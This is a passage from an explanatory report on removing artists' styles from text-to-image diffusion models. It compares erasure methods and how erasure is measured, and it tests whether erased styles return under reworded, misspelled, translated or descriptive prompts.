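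During generation, CAPE subtracts these directions from the keys and values of the self-attention layers. It leaves the queries unchanged because they have more to do with layout. It scales the subtraction by a factor from 0.6 to 1.8, which is higher in places that respond strongly to the style, such as a swirling sky. A factor of 1 removes the style component, and a higher factor reverses it, similar to ESD's mirror image.

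So the intervention has moved from the point where the artist's name enters the model to the layers that handle the look of the picture. This still doesn't remove the style, because the weights don't change and the style returns when the software stops subtracting. Other work still changes the weights but balances erasing and preserving differently. EraseDiff, for example, treats the two aims as one constrained optimisation problem, according to Zhang and colleagues, so the training pursues one aim subject to a condition on the other.

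Zhang and colleagues tested CAPE on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with seven artists, three prompts for each and five random starts per prompt. They conclude that it weakens brushwork, texture and local colour while changing objects and composition less than other methods do. However, the method that removed style best depended on the measure. CAPE came first on a comparison of texture statistics, ESD-x on the style descriptor of Somepalli and colleagues, and MACE, which combines closed-form edits like UCE's with LoRAs, on the drop in CLIP score for the artist's style.

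## How can one tell that a style is gone and that other styles are intact?

Measures of erasure often disagree, as they did in the tests of CAPE, because nobody can measure style directly. Researchers use substitutes that are also affected by other features, such as a picture's subject, palette or layout. A claim of erasure also means both that prompts naming the erased style should no longer produce it and that pictures from all other prompts should be as good as before.

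### Measuring how close a picture is to an artist

The simplest score comes from CLIP, which turns pictures and texts into vectors in a shared space. A researcher computes the cosine of the angle between the vector for a generated picture and the vector for a text such as "a painting by Van Gogh". A cosine of 1 means the vectors point the same way, and a cosine near 0 means they have little in common. If the cosine is lower after the model is edited, its pictures are less similar to whatever CLIP associates with the name.

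But CLIP learned from captioned images, and captions with Van Gogh's name often accompany sunflowers, cypresses or a village under a starry sky. An ordinary photograph of sunflowers may therefore score too high for Van Gogh's style. The score also depends on how well CLIP has learned the artist's style. If CLIP did place Greg Rutkowski's name close to epic fantasy painting in general, any competent painting of a dragon would score high for his style.

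Comparing generated pictures with an artist's actual works avoids relying on the artist's name. The most common tool for this is the Contrastive Style Descriptor (CSD), which Somepalli and colleagues used for their Rutkowski scores. They started from CLIP and trained it further on 511,921 images whose captions contained at least one of 3,840 style tags, such as an artist, a movement or a medium. The training moves the vectors of two pictures closer together if they share a tag and further apart if they don't. It also moves the vectors of altered copies of the same picture closer together. Object-recognition networks are usually trained this way on copies with blur or changed colours, so that they learn to ignore those differences. Somepalli and colleagues left those alterations out because they change the style, and kept flips, rotations and resizing.

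Somepalli and colleagues tested CSD on 80,096 works by 1,119 artists from WikiArt, an online collection. For each of about 16,000 works, they used CSD to find the most similar picture among the other 64,000. The match was by the same artist 64.6% of the time, compared with 59.4% for CLIP's picture vectors and 0.09% for a random guess. Gram matrices, an older measure that records which visual features occur together in a picture, found the same artist 25.9% of the time. CAPE came first on a Gram-matrix measure, although Zhang and colleagues combined several layers of the network and Somepalli and colleagues used only one.

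CSD is thus good at finding an artist's other work. It doesn't follow that its score says how much of a style one picture contains, and Frochte (2026), in *When Style Similarity Scores Fail*, tested exactly this. He collected 1,799 public-domain works by 91 artists and computed for each artist $k$ a discrimination gap:

$$g_k = w_k - c_k$$

Here $w_k$ is the median cosine between two works by the artist, and $c_k$ is the highest median cosine between the artist's works and those of any other artist. A negative gap means that, according to CSD, the artist's works resemble another artist's more than they resemble each other.

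The gap was negative for 23 of the 91 artists. The median cosine was 0.335 between two Raphaels and 0.420 between a Raphael and a Mantegna. Isaac Levitan's landscapes were closer to Ivan Shishkin's than to one another. Many of these results are uncertain because there were only about 20 works per artist. When Frochte resampled the works, only Eugène Delacroix and Kawanabe Kyōsai stayed clearly below zero. But the number of negative gaps stayed near 22 across the resamples, and only ten artists had a gap of at least 0.15. He found the same pattern with CLIP and two other vision networks, so changing the network probably won't solve the problem.

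Part of this problem has a simple remedy. Goya's works cluster so tightly that works by several other painters, including Delacroix, are closer to Goya's than to the same painter's other works. A correction called CSLS, from research on word translation, lowers the similarity scores of pictures in crowded regions. When Frochte scored pictures by their average similarity to many works by an artist, as evaluations usually do, CSLS cut the number of negative gaps from 15 to 4.

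Fixed cut-offs also look doubtful. Somepalli and colleagues chose theirs (0.5 and 0.8) after inspecting generated pictures, and they compared each picture with the average vector of the artist's paintings. In Frochte's collection, pairs of works by the Russian painter Mikhail Vrubel have a median cosine of only 0.149. If an artist's works have an average cosine of $w$ with each other, the cosine between one work and the average of many is roughly $\sqrt{w}$. For Vrubel this is about 0.39, so a typical work of his would fall below the 0.5 cut-off and be classed as lacking his style.

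A researcher can also use CSD to compare pictures generated before and after an edit, which requires no works by the artist. Zhang and colleagues do this for CAPE, but they warn that the distance may grow simply because the edit has changed the whole picture. They advise interpreting the distance alongside a measure of how much content survives.

LPIPS has this weakness in a stronger form, because it measures how much a picture has changed and can't separate a change of style from a change of content. It compares the features of two pictures position by position, so moving boats to the other side of a harbour produces a large distance even if the brushwork looks the same. Researchers also use LPIPS to check that an edit has preserved the content, but *ArtNVG* (2024), a paper on painting 3D scenes in an artist's style, notes that style may distort that measurement.

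### Judges that name the artist

A style classifier's output is easier to interpret because it is one name from a fixed list. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *UNLEARNCANVAS*, trained a classifier on WikiArt, and it was right for 85.4% of real paintings it had not seen. They also fine-tuned two versions of Stable Diffusion on WikiArt and generated paintings in the style of each artist. The classifier named the artist in the prompt for only 41.2% of the pictures from version 1.5 and 56.7% of those from version 2.0. They attribute the low figures to the difficulty of recognising styles in WikiArt, though the models may also have imitated some artists badly. If a test of erasure counts every picture that the classifier doesn't assign to the artist as a success, version 1.5 would score 58.8% before any style was erased.

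A classifier can also learn to identify an artist by subject rather than style. If most of the ballet dancers in the training set are by Degas, it may recognise Degas by the dancers.

Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, don't need training on each artist. Konovalova and colleagues used one, GPT-4o, to test SHIFT. In *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Shi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2026) tested ten methods of erasing either Van Gogh or Kelly McKernan from Stable Diffusion 1.4. They used GPT-5 to name the style of the resulting pictures and also computed LPIPS, so the two measures can be compared. The table shows seven of the methods. Two are new to this report: SLD, which steers away from a concept during generation, and GLoCE, which tries to erase it only in the part of the picture where it appears. NLCE is Shi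 and colleagues' own method.

| Method | Van Gogh: LPIPS | Van Gogh: GPT-5 still names him | McKernan: LPIPS | McKernan: GPT-5 still names her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | – | 95% | – | 80% |
| UCE | 0.25 | 95% | 0.25 | 80% |
| RECE | 0.31 | 80% | 0.29 | 55% |
| ESD-x | 0.40 | 75% | 0.37 | 81% |
| ESD-u | 0.35 | 100% | 0.30 | 100% |
| SLD | 0.21 | 95% | 0.22 | 50% |
| GLoCE | 0.43 | 96% | 0.41 | 97% |
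| NLCE | 0.45 | 55% | 0.43 | 55% |

The two measures often give conflicting results. GLoCE changed the Van Gogh pictures more than any method except NLCE, but GPT-5 recognised him as often as before. SLD changed the McKernan pictures the least, but GPT-5 recognised her least often after SLD. RECE's developers called its erasure thorough based on LPIPS, but Van Gogh was still recognisable in 80% of pictures.

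I would not simply believe GPT-5 either.

After erasure with ESD-u, GPT-5 named the artist in every picture, more often than for the unedited model. But it may have identified the artist from the subject rather than the style, because the prompts describe scenes and compositions typical of each artist. Shi and colleagues don't report checking GPT-5's answers against human ones. Their results for UCE conflict with those of Konovalova and colleagues, who found that GPT-4o detected far less of Van Gogh's style after the edit. Konovalova and colleagues used FLUX and asked a different question, so both results may be right, but neither is strong evidence about the other's setting.

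Human raters are the natural judges of style, since Somepalli and colleagues define it as what people identify with an artist. But raters who don't know the artist need varied reference works. If they see only *The Starry Night*, any village at night may look like a Van Gogh, whereas a mix of portraits, orchards and interiors helps them notice what the paintings share. Raters should probably also see works by similar painters, or they may attribute any Impressionist image to Monet.

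Automatic scores don't always agree with human raters. In style transfer, which repaints a photograph in the style of another picture, researchers often use a loss that compares the result with the style picture. The UnlearnCanvas paper cites earlier work in which this loss led to very different conclusions from a user study. CSD may also disagree with human raters, because its training labels come from captions rather than from people who compared pictures.

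### A test with artificial styles

According to Zhang and colleagues, the developers of earlier erasure methods had tested each method on at most seven styles, and none had measured the effect on other styles numerically. Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, UnlearnCanvas, tests both whether the erased style is gone and whether the other styles are intact. It uses artificial styles to avoid the difficulty of recognising real painters.

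Zhang and colleagues took 20 photographs of each of 20 kinds of object, including dogs, towers and sandwiches. They used Fotor, an online photo editor, to repaint each photograph in 60 styles, which produced 24,000 pictures, each labelled with a style and an object. Some styles are named after painters, such as Van Gogh, Monet and Picasso, and others have names like Crayon, Rust and Winter. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on these pictures, with captions like "An image of dogs in Van Gogh style", and trained one classifier for the styles and another for the objects. The style classifier correctly identified the style of 98.8% of the fine-tuned model's pictures, so its errors hardly matter.

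After erasing a style, they compute three scores. *Unlearning accuracy* is the share of pictures prompted with the erased style that the classifier does not assign to that style. *In-domain retain accuracy* is the share of pictures prompted with other styles that the classifier assigns to the right style. *Cross-domain retain accuracy* is the equivalent score for objects, so it shows whether a model can still draw a horse after Van Gogh's style is erased. They also report FID, which measures the statistical difference between a set of generated pictures and a reference set. Lower FID is better.

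These were the results for nine methods in 2024. The FID values average over the erasure of styles and objects.

| Method | Unlearning accuracy | In-domain retention | Cross-domain retention | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-x | 98.6% | 81.0% | 94.0% | 65.6 |
| UCE | 98.4% | 60.2% | 47.7% | 182.0 |
| Scissorhands | 95.8% | 80.4% | 43.3% | 119.3 |
| EraseDiff | 92.4% | 73.9% | 98.9% | 81.4 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 88.5% | 56.8% | 46.6% | 131.4 |
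| SalUn | 86.3% | 90.4% | 95.1% | 61.1 |
| SPM | 60.9% | 92.4% | 84.3% | 59.8 |
| Concept Ablation | 60.8% | 96.0% | 92.7% | 54.2 |
| SEOT | 56.9% | 94.7% | 84.3% | 62.4 |

Scissorhands resets some weights, then repairs the model. SalUn looks for the weights that matter most to the target and trains them to produce a random substitute. SPM adds small adapters that the software can switch on and off, and SEOT suppresses the unwanted words during generation.

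ESD-x and UCE removed the erased style about equally well, but UCE lost half of the objects and ESD-x lost very few. Concept Ablation kept nearly all the other styles and objects, but 39% of its pictures still had the erased style. No method reached 90% on all three scores. Zhang and colleagues conclude that objects are harder to retain than other styles. When erasing a style, this was true of six of the nine methods, but ESD-x, EraseDiff and SalUn retained objects better than other styles.

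UCE may have performed poorly partly because Zhang and colleagues used the next style in alphabetical order as the replacement, rather than a neutral word such as "art".

The benchmark's precision also has drawbacks. Its Van Gogh style is a Fotor filter that treats a dog and a sandwich alike, whereas Van Gogh's own style changed within a few years from the dark browns of *The Potato Eaters* to the yellows of Arles. The retention score is an average across styles, and Zhang and colleagues used 50 of the 60 styles in their experiments, so a method that completely destroyed one close neighbour of the erased style would lose only about two percentage points.

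### Where Van Gogh ends and Munch begins

The sky in Edvard Munch's *The Scream* consists of long, wavy bands that many people would associate with Van Gogh. If a developer erases Van Gogh's style and prompts for Munch then produce stiffer skies, it isn't obvious whether the edit has damaged Munch's style or only removed Van Gogh's, as intended.

If the goal is removal, the never-trained control shows, in principle, how much erasure should affect other styles. A model trained without Van Gogh's works would still have been trained on Munch's, and would presumably imitate Munch about as well as the original model does. It might do slightly worse, because the original may have learned part of its skill with wavy strokes from Van Gogh. Erasing Van Gogh should make the model worse at imitating Munch only by that amount.

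Suppression has no such baseline, so somebody has to choose which styles to protect. With UCE, the developer decides whether to put Munch on the preserve list. NLCE automates the choice. It searches for Wikipedia titles whose embeddings resemble that of the target's name, then discards abstract terms and pages with few views. It ranks the rest by how similar their pictures are to the target's, as measured by CLIP, and protects the best matches. Applied to painters, the page-view filter would favour famous artists, so a little-known artist with a similar style could go unprotected. The results also depend on how the target is worded. For the dog breed "Chow", the search returned people called Wendy Choo and Chumlee, and the erasure failed. When the target was worded as "Chow (Dog Breed)", the search returned Pomeranians and corgis.

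The erased artist has an interest in a broad removal that covers similar styles, because a convincing imitation under a neighbour's name is still an imitation, but the neighbours and the people who want to use their styles have an interest in a narrower one. One artist's request seems a weak reason to remove a style that others share, which favours keeping Munch intact. The choice is harder for Delacroix and Goya, because CSD places Delacroix's works closer to Goya's than to each other. A developer who kept editing until CSD detected no trace of Delacroix would probably have to damage Goya's style as well.

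Shi and colleagues measured damage to related concepts mostly on dogs and flowers, where the classes are clear. After they erased the Bluetick, a hunting dog, from Stable Diffusion 1.4, the model drew other breeds correctly for 57% of prompts with UCE, 67% with ESD-x, 73% with RECE and 76% with NLCE. When they erased the Chesapeake Bay Retriever, it drew other breeds correctly for 79% of prompts with NLCE and 49% with UCE, but the retriever itself was still recognisable in 16% of pictures with NLCE and 4% with UCE.

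Their evidence on painters is thinner. After NLCE erased Van Gogh, GPT-5 still identified the styles of the nine other artists 97% of the time. But the classical artists among them were Picasso, Rembrandt, Warhol and Caravaggio, none of whom paints much like Van Gogh, so the result is little evidence about Munch. Shi and colleagues skip one further experiment on painters because, they argue, artistic style lacks "neighbor-structured semantics". Frochte's results suggest otherwise. An independent database of painters covers 19 of his 23 artists with negative gaps, and it links 12 of those 19 to their closest rival through a shared movement or style, influence, or teaching.

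Removing a single combination of object and style is even harder than removing a whole style. In another UnlearnCanvas experiment, the model was supposed to forget one combination, such as dogs in the Van Gogh style, but still produce cats in that style and dogs in other styles. ESD-x reached an unlearning accuracy of 91%, but afterwards the style appeared in only 5% of the pictures requested of other objects in that style, and the object appeared in only 15% of those requested of it in other styles. For SalUn, these figures were 62% and 71%, with an unlearning accuracy of 42%. The scoring favors methods that remove too much, because a picture counts as a success only if it has neither the object nor the style, so a dog in Picasso's style counts as a failure even though it would be a sensible result.

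### A hundred artists at once, or six in a row

A company that offers erasure will have to do it for many artists. Gandikota and colleagues cite a count of more than 1,800 artists whose styles diffusion models can imitate. UCE can erase 100 before quality suffers, which is about one in eighteen.

When the original and edited models were given the same everyday captions and starting noise, the LPIPS distance between their pictures rose from 0.05 with one artist erased to 0.13 with ten and 0.30 with a hundred. FID rose only from 14.4 to 15.1 over this range, but jumped to 72.4 with 500 artists erased. So with a hundred artists erased, the model draws noticeably different pictures of about the same quality.

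UCE changed images in other artists' styles less, as measured by LPIPS, than ESD-x, Concept Ablation and a third fine-tuning method did. UCE had the advantage of a long list of artists to preserve. Gandikota and colleagues report that this list also reduced the damage to the styles of artists who were on neither the preserve list nor the erase list.

One proposed explanation for the collapse at 500 artists is that a model needs a critical mass of artists to draw well. The formula for the edit allows a simpler explanation. Each matrix takes embeddings with 768 entries, so it can satisfy at most 768 independent constraints exactly. A thousand names exceed that limit, so the edit can only approximate the constraints, and the approximation presumably gets worse as more names are redirected to "art". Ordinary words such as "dog" are on neither list, but their embeddings overlap with those of the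 redirected names, so the edit can affect them too.

Artists will ask for removal at different times, so a model may have to unlearn styles one after another. Zhang and colleagues erased six UnlearnCanvas styles in sequence and averaged the two retention scores after each step. For ESD-x, the average fell from 77% after the first style to 13% after the sixth. For UCE, it fell from 81% after the first style to 29% after the second and 11% after the sixth. Concept Ablation and SalUn had the highest averages, at about 60%. Gandikota and colleagues had also noticed that ESD damages a model more when it erases artists in sequence.

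Earlier erasures also weakened. The unlearning accuracy for the first style fell from 100% to 75% with ESD-x and from 84% to 64% with SalUn. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the model kept residual knowledge of the style and that later edits reactivated it. The ESD-x drop may instead have come from the classifier, which has to choose from a fixed list of styles. By the sixth step the ESD-x model could draw very little, and the classifier may have assigned some of the failed images to the first style. Abstractionism was among the six styles. SalUn's model still worked reasonably well, so its drop is better evidence of residual knowledge.

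A developer who has kept the original model can avoid making the edits in sequence. With UCE, it is easy to return to the original weights and rerun the edit with a longer list. This is much less attractive with slower methods such as ESD.

### Broken models that pass the test

Shi and colleagues also erased ten dog breeds together. By target accuracy alone, MACE was the best of the ten methods, since only 0.4% of its pictures still showed the erased breed named in the prompt. But the model had more or less stopped drawing recognisable dogs. It produced the right breed for only 1.5% of the prompts for other breeds, and its CLIP score fell from 35.0 to 21.7.

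A picture ruined in this way scores well on the measures of erasure. A classifier is unlikely to label it a Van Gogh, so it counts as a success. It is far from the original picture, so LPIPS is high, and its CSD similarity to the artist's works will usually be low. The label the classifier gives instead can also mislead. When Zhang and colleagues erased objects with ESD-x, the classifier labelled many of the results "Sea" or "Trees", although the pictures contained no clear object, only textures that resembled waves and foliage.

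Combining the scores helps if the formula punishes a bad result on either side. Shi and colleagues use the harmonic mean of the erasure rate and the retention rate,

$$H_o = \frac{2}{(1-\mathrm{Acc}_t)^{-1} + \mathrm{Acc}_r^{-1}},$$

where $\mathrm{Acc}_t$ is how often the target still appears and $\mathrm{Acc}_r$ how often the other classes come out right. For MACE and the ten dogs this gives 3%, whereas an ordinary average of the two rates would give 51%. NLCE scores 81%, although it left the erased breeds recognisable in 27% of pictures.

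Retention scores cover only prompts that don't mention the erased style. A model could draw everything else well but produce a grey smear for "a harbour in the style of Van Gogh", and none of the three UnlearnCanvas accuracies would reflect the problem. Running the benchmark's object classifier on the pictures for the erased style as well would reveal it.

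## Does the style come back when the prompt is reworded?

The prompts in UnlearnCanvas all follow one pattern, but people word their prompts in many ways, and a style that disappears under one wording may come back under another. The early erasure methods were hardly tested for this. *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (Moon, Lee and colleagues, 2024) reports that ESD and UCE were evaluated with one prompt per concept, MACE with five and Concept Ablation with ten. Receler, a 2024 method that puts the erasure into a small added network, was tested on paraphrases, with 50 prompts per concept, but only for objects and nudity, not for painters' styles.

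### Six ways to reword a request

A tester can vary a readable prompt in at least six ways, and a return of the style means something different in each case.

| Variation | Example | What a return would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| New sentence around the name | "Van Gogh's take on a harbour at dawn" | The edit fits only certain sentences |
| Misspelling, partial name or nickname | "a harbour by Van Gough", "a harbour by Vincent" | The edit covers only one form of the name |
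| Another language | "un port dans le style de Van Gogh" | The edit depends on the English words around the name |
| Title of a work | "a harbour painted like *The Starry Night*" | The model links the title to the look |
| Places and motifs | "a harbour near Arles with cypresses and sunflowers" | The model links the look to what he painted |
| Description of the look | "a harbour in thick swirling strokes, blue and yellow night" | The model can paint this way, whoever it learned that from |

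A prompt can still name the artist when the sentence around the name is new, or when the name is misspelled or the prompt is translated. If any of these changes brings the style back, the edit was narrow and failed even as suppression, because a user could get around it with a misspelling.

Results are harder to interpret when the prompt uses a painting's title, because "The Starry Night" may lead the model to reproduce one memorised picture. The tester should therefore ask for a subject that isn't in the painting, such as a harbour. A harbour with the painting's strokes and colours would be evidence that the model can still produce the style.

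When the prompt names a place or motif, the main risk is again that the judge mistakes the subject for the style. An easy check is to ask the model for a photograph of the same scene. If the judge still labels the photograph "Van Gogh", it is recognising the motif.

A prompt that describes the look without referring to the artist comes closest to testing whether the model can still render the style, but thick strokes and strong yellows also appear in many other painters' work.

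### New sentences and other languages

Moon and colleagues tested new prompts for 33 concepts, ten of them artists' styles. For each concept, a language model listed things that can vary in a picture, such as lighting, clothing and posture, then wrote about 10,000 prompts, each built around one to three of these. Translations add another 5,000 prompts, and an automated search for adversarial prompts adds 1,000. For styles, Moon and colleagues instructed the language model to evoke the artist clearly, for example by naming the style. The 10,000 prompts therefore mostly test the effect of changing the words around the name.

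Moon and colleagues used seven methods to erase each style separately from Stable Diffusion 1.5. To check whether the style was still present, they used InternVL, a vision-language model, to compare each picture with three that the unedited model had made from the same prompt. For celebrities, they used a face detector instead. The table shows how often the target was detected. Selective Amnesia, one of the seven methods, trains the model on substitute pictures while protecting the weights that matter most for everything else.

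| Method | Ten styles, English | Van Gogh, English | Ten styles, five other languages | Ten celebrities, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 63.8% | 67.9% | 43.8% | 62.8% |
| Concept Ablation | 41.3% | 30.0% | 23.5% | 2.2% |
| UCE | 36.3% | 24.2% | 20.1% | 0.1% |
| SLD | 21.3% | 11.1% | 10.3% | 1.2% |
| Selective Amnesia | 19.9% | 17.6% | 10.3% | 0.2% |
| MACE | 19.6% | 14.6% | 7.5% | 0.2% |
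| ESD-x | 9.8% | 2.9% | 3.1% | 8.5% |
| Receler | 3.8% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 0.8% |

UCE erased celebrities almost perfectly, but with styles the edited model still succeeded more than half as often as the unedited one. The prompts may explain part of this gap. One Van Gogh prompt, for a Paris street "painted in the thick, heavy impasto of Van Gogh", describes the look as well as naming the artist. UCE redirects the name but not the phrase "thick, heavy impasto". Celebrity prompts rarely describe the face, so once the name stops working, usually nothing else in the prompt identifies the person. If this explanation is right, some of the 36% came from the description, but the benchmark can't separate its effect from the name's.

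InternVL, the judge, also makes mistakes. On a separate collection of AI-generated art in five broad styles, such as Impressionism and Ukiyo-e, it recognised the right style in 82.5% of pictures and wrongly reported a style in 4.7%. Its reference pictures come from the same prompt as the picture under test, so they share the subject as well as the style. One prompt in the style category asks for Édouard Manet himself sitting at a café. InternVL found Manet's style in the result, partly because the man had a beard and hat like the men in the reference pictures.

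InternVL also had instructions to answer yes only when it had no doubt. This may be one reason UCE looks much better here than in the tests by Shi and colleagues, where GPT-5 still recognised Van Gogh in 95% of pictures. GPT-5 only had to name a style, and a picture with a weakened Van Gogh style might still resemble his work more than any other artist's.

Receler's low figures are the best evidence in the table that an erasure can hold across many sentences. But Receler also made the model worse at drawing other things, including some that have nothing to do with painting. Moon and colleagues picked the 100 dictionary words that CLIP places closest to each target and asked the models for a photo of each one. The unedited model drew the right thing in 70% of pictures. This fell to 34% after Receler erased a style, but stayed at 70% after UCE did.

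Moon and colleagues used a language model to translate 1,000 of the English prompts for each concept into Spanish, French, German, Italian and Portuguese. The erased styles appeared less often in these languages than in English. The unedited model also produced the styles less often in these languages, but that doesn't explain the whole decline. UCE kept 57% of the unedited model's success rate in English and 46% in the other languages, while ESD-x kept 15% and 7%. All seven methods show the same pattern.

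This is only weak reassurance, because translation barely changes a painter's name. "Claude Monet" is "Claude Monet" in all five languages, so a method that disables the name in English should mostly disable it in French. A name in another script, such as Katsushika Hokusai's in Japanese characters, would be a harder test because the text encoder would receive entirely different tokens.

An erased name can start working again when the rest of the prompt is translated, even if the name itself stays the same. After Concept Ablation erased Taylor Swift, the face detector found her in 2% of the pictures from English prompts but in 42% to 49% of those from translated ones. For Tom Cruise, the figure rose from under 1% to between 33% and 44%. The other eight celebrities came back much less often or not at all, and the ten styles showed no similar rise.

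### Misspelled names and nameless descriptions

Kumari and colleagues had already found that "Van Gough" still produced the style after an edit to the text embedding alone. A misspelling probably works because its embedding lies near that of the correct name, and the model responds similarly to nearby embeddings. Pham, Truong and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with an object in *A Concept is More Than a Word*, where they added random noise to the embedding of "a photo of Church" in the unedited model. With a noise ratio of 0.3, an image classifier still ranked "church" first for 75% of the pictures, compared with 86% without noise. An edit that changes the model's response to a single embedding could easily leave its response to nearby embeddings unchanged.

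Wei, Nakashima and Garcia (2025), in *EMMA*, tested distorted names and also removed the name altogether. Their benchmark covers 206 concepts, including 40 painters from Leonardo da Vinci to Andy Warhol. For each painter they used four kinds of prompt:

- the plain name, as in "a photo in the style of Claude Monet"
- the name fused with another word, as in "romanticClaudeMonet"
- five short descriptions without the name, written by ChatGPT
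- five longer versions of those descriptions.

They generated 30 pictures per prompt and ran them through a classifier that covers 129 styles. They report how often the classifier did not detect the erased style. The table instead gives the share of pictures in which it did.

| Model | Plain name | Fused name | Short description | Long description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 67.8% | 47.4% | 18.6% | 10.9% |
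| Concept Ablation | 13.6% | 10.7% | 13.5% | 8.7% |
| MACE | 3.6% | 4.9% | 11.6% | 6.9% |
| UCE | 4.7% | 4.0% | 8.4% | 6.0% |
| ESD | 1.7% | 2.0% | 6.5% | 4.5% |

Fusing an artist's name with another word didn't bring the styles back. The unedited model produced the style for nearly half of these strings, but the models edited with MACE, UCE or ESD did so less than 5% of the time. These edits are evidently less brittle than a change to one embedding.

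Wei and colleagues did not test nicknames for painters because, they reasoned, proper nouns lack synonyms. This leaves a gap, since artists often have several names. El Greco, one of the painters on their list, was named Doménikos Theotokópoulos, and "El Greco" is a nickname meaning "the Greek". A developer who erased only one of these names would not know whether the other still produced his style.

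Descriptions rarely brought the styles back. After ESD, a short description produced the right style in 6.5% of pictures. But the unedited model produced it in only 18.6%, so about a third of the original rate remained. UCE left 45% of that rate, MACE 62% and Concept Ablation 73%. When prompts used the plain name, the same four methods left 3%, 7%, 5% and 20% of the unedited model's rate. The edits thus removed almost all of the model's ability to produce the styles from a name, but left much of its ability to produce them from descriptions, which was limited even before editing.

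Wei and colleagues conclude that these methods remove concepts only superficially, but their evidence is much stronger for objects than for styles. The unedited model drew the right object from 77% of the long descriptions. MACE reduced the success rate of the plain name to 1.4%, but the long descriptions still worked 29.5% of the time. Few things other than a dog match a description like "a loyal companion with a wagging tail", whereas a painter's style is harder to describe, and Stable Diffusion is worse at following descriptions of style.

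People also found the descriptions of styles less clear than those of objects. Wei and colleagues showed four native English speakers a sample of the descriptions and asked them to choose the right concept from five options, two of which were visually similar to the right one. They were right every time for objects and 80% of the time for painters. The test used only the text, so it doesn't show how well people would recognise the style in the pictures.

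Descriptions recovered the style less often after the edits, but this may not be because the model lost that particular style. ESD reduced the success rate of short descriptions by 65%, but it also reduced the success rate for similar painters it was not meant to erase from 68.7% to 20.0%, a fall of 71%. UCE reduced the two rates by 55% and 56%. General damage to the model's ability to imitate painters could account for both of these results. MACE provides better evidence of a targeted effect, because it reduced the success rate of descriptions by 38% and that of similar painters by only 15%.

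The content of the description also matters. Wei and colleagues' example for Van Gogh mentions Arles, Saint-Rémy, starry nights, sunflowers and cypress trees, followed by "impasto brushwork" and "vibrating complementary colors". Because it combines places, motifs and the look of the paintings in one sentence, any of these could be responsible if the style returns. Testing each in a separate prompt would make it much easier to find the cause.

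### Erasing with many prompts

If one word doesn't exhaust a concept, a developer could erase it with many prompts instead of one. This is the idea behind Diversified Unlearning, which Pham and colleagues offer as an addition to existing methods. In place of the bare name $c$, they train on the name in a range of contexts $k$, and they put the anchor into the same contexts:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{k}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,k+c) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t,k+c_{\text{anchor}}) \rVert^2\,\right]$$

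The contexts are actions, such as waving, when the target is a celebrity, and subjects, such as a fox with a bushy tail, when the target is Kelly McKernan's style. A language model writes the prompts, and Pham and colleagues keep only those that reliably make the original model produce the target. Most of the methods then train on 20 of these prompts.

A small calculation shows what this should do. Suppose, as in the toy model of UCE, that a matrix handles the embeddings, that the embedding of a prompt is the sum of its parts, and that the name and all the contexts point in perpendicular directions of equal length. Let $v$ be the change in output that turns the artist's look into plain painting. With $N$ contexts, the smallest change to the matrix that satisfies every training prompt has these effects:

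$$\text{on the name: } \frac{N}{N+1}\,v, \qquad \text{on each context: } \frac{1}{N+1}\,v, \qquad \text{on anything perpendicular to them: } 0$$

With a single context, such as "a photo of", half of the change falls on the name and half on the context. The edit works perfectly for the training prompt, where the halves add up to $v$. In a new sentence, only the name's half applies, so half of the style survives. With 20 contexts, the name takes 95% of the change and each context about 5%, so the erasure holds in nearly any sentence and the other words change less. A description of the strokes that shares no direction with the name or the contexts doesn't change at all, however many contexts the developer uses. If the description overlaps with one of the contexts, the more contexts the developer uses, the less it changes.

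A real network isn't linear, but the results of Pham and colleagues fit this picture fairly well. They erased five objects at once, including a church and a parachute, and counted how often a classifier still had the object among its top five answers. With ordinary ESD, it did for 7% of plainly worded prompts and 36% of prompts that placed the object in a scene. With the diversified version, the figures were 31% and 14%. So ordinary ESD had partly learned to fail on one kind of sentence, and a benchmark that used only that kind would have ranked the two versions in the wrong order.

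Prompts that leave out the name are a harder test of whether a method has erased the concept or only the word. Pham and colleagues tried this with the video-game character Mario, using a description of a short Italian plumber with a red hat and a moustache in Nintendo's style. They tested ESD and UCE, along with three newer erasure methods called AP, AGE and ACE. A vision-language model scored how much the results resembled Mario, on a scale up to 100.

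| Method | Original version | Diversified version |
|---|---|---|
| UCE | 77.3 | 84.6 |
| ESD | 48.5 | 59.1 |
| AP | 38.1 | 33.8 |
| AGE | 15.4 | 9.4 |
| ACE | 1.4 | 5.3 |

Diversifying the training prompts weakened the erasure for three of the five methods. The paper's main text gives this result only for AP, one of the two methods that improved, and the rest are in the appendix. The mixed outcome is not surprising, because every training prompt still contains the artist's name, the word that was supposed to be too narrow, and only the rest of the prompt varies.

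Pham and colleagues erased only McKernan's style. They generated 1,000 pictures in her style and 960 in the styles of 24 other artists. The erasure of her style hardly changed. The LPIPS distance from the original pictures rose by 0.01 for ESD and UCE, stayed the same for AP, and fell by 0.01 for AGE and 0.05 for ACE. The CLIP match between the pictures and prompts for her style, which should be low after erasure, rose for three of the five methods. The other artists' styles were better preserved. The LPIPS distance for their pictures fell from 0.54 to 0.44 with ESD, and it also fell with the other four methods.

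Pham and colleagues suggest that their prompts didn't suit McKernan's work. McKernan never painted a fox with a bushy tail, so a prompt for one may not evoke much of the artist's style, which would leave the model little to unlearn. They also doubt their measure, since a picture that keeps the content but loses the style can get a higher CLIP score than one that keeps the style but loses the content. Both points are reasonable, and they leave the study with no clear evidence that varied prompts erase a painter's style more deeply. The study also didn't test a prompt that describes McKernan's work without naming the artist.

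For UCE, Pham and colleagues vary the name's embedding instead of the sentence, replacing 0.1% of it with the embedding of a related phrase, such as "a painting". When erasing ten celebrities, they also tried random noise in place of the phrase. Noise worked about equally well, with a resemblance score of 2.9, compared with 2.8 for the phrase and 4.5 for ordinary UCE. It also preserved other celebrities better, scoring 37 against the phrase's 24. The improvement in erasure may therefore come from blurring the name slightly and have little to do with describing the concept more fully.

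### Choosing prompts that can separate skill from residue

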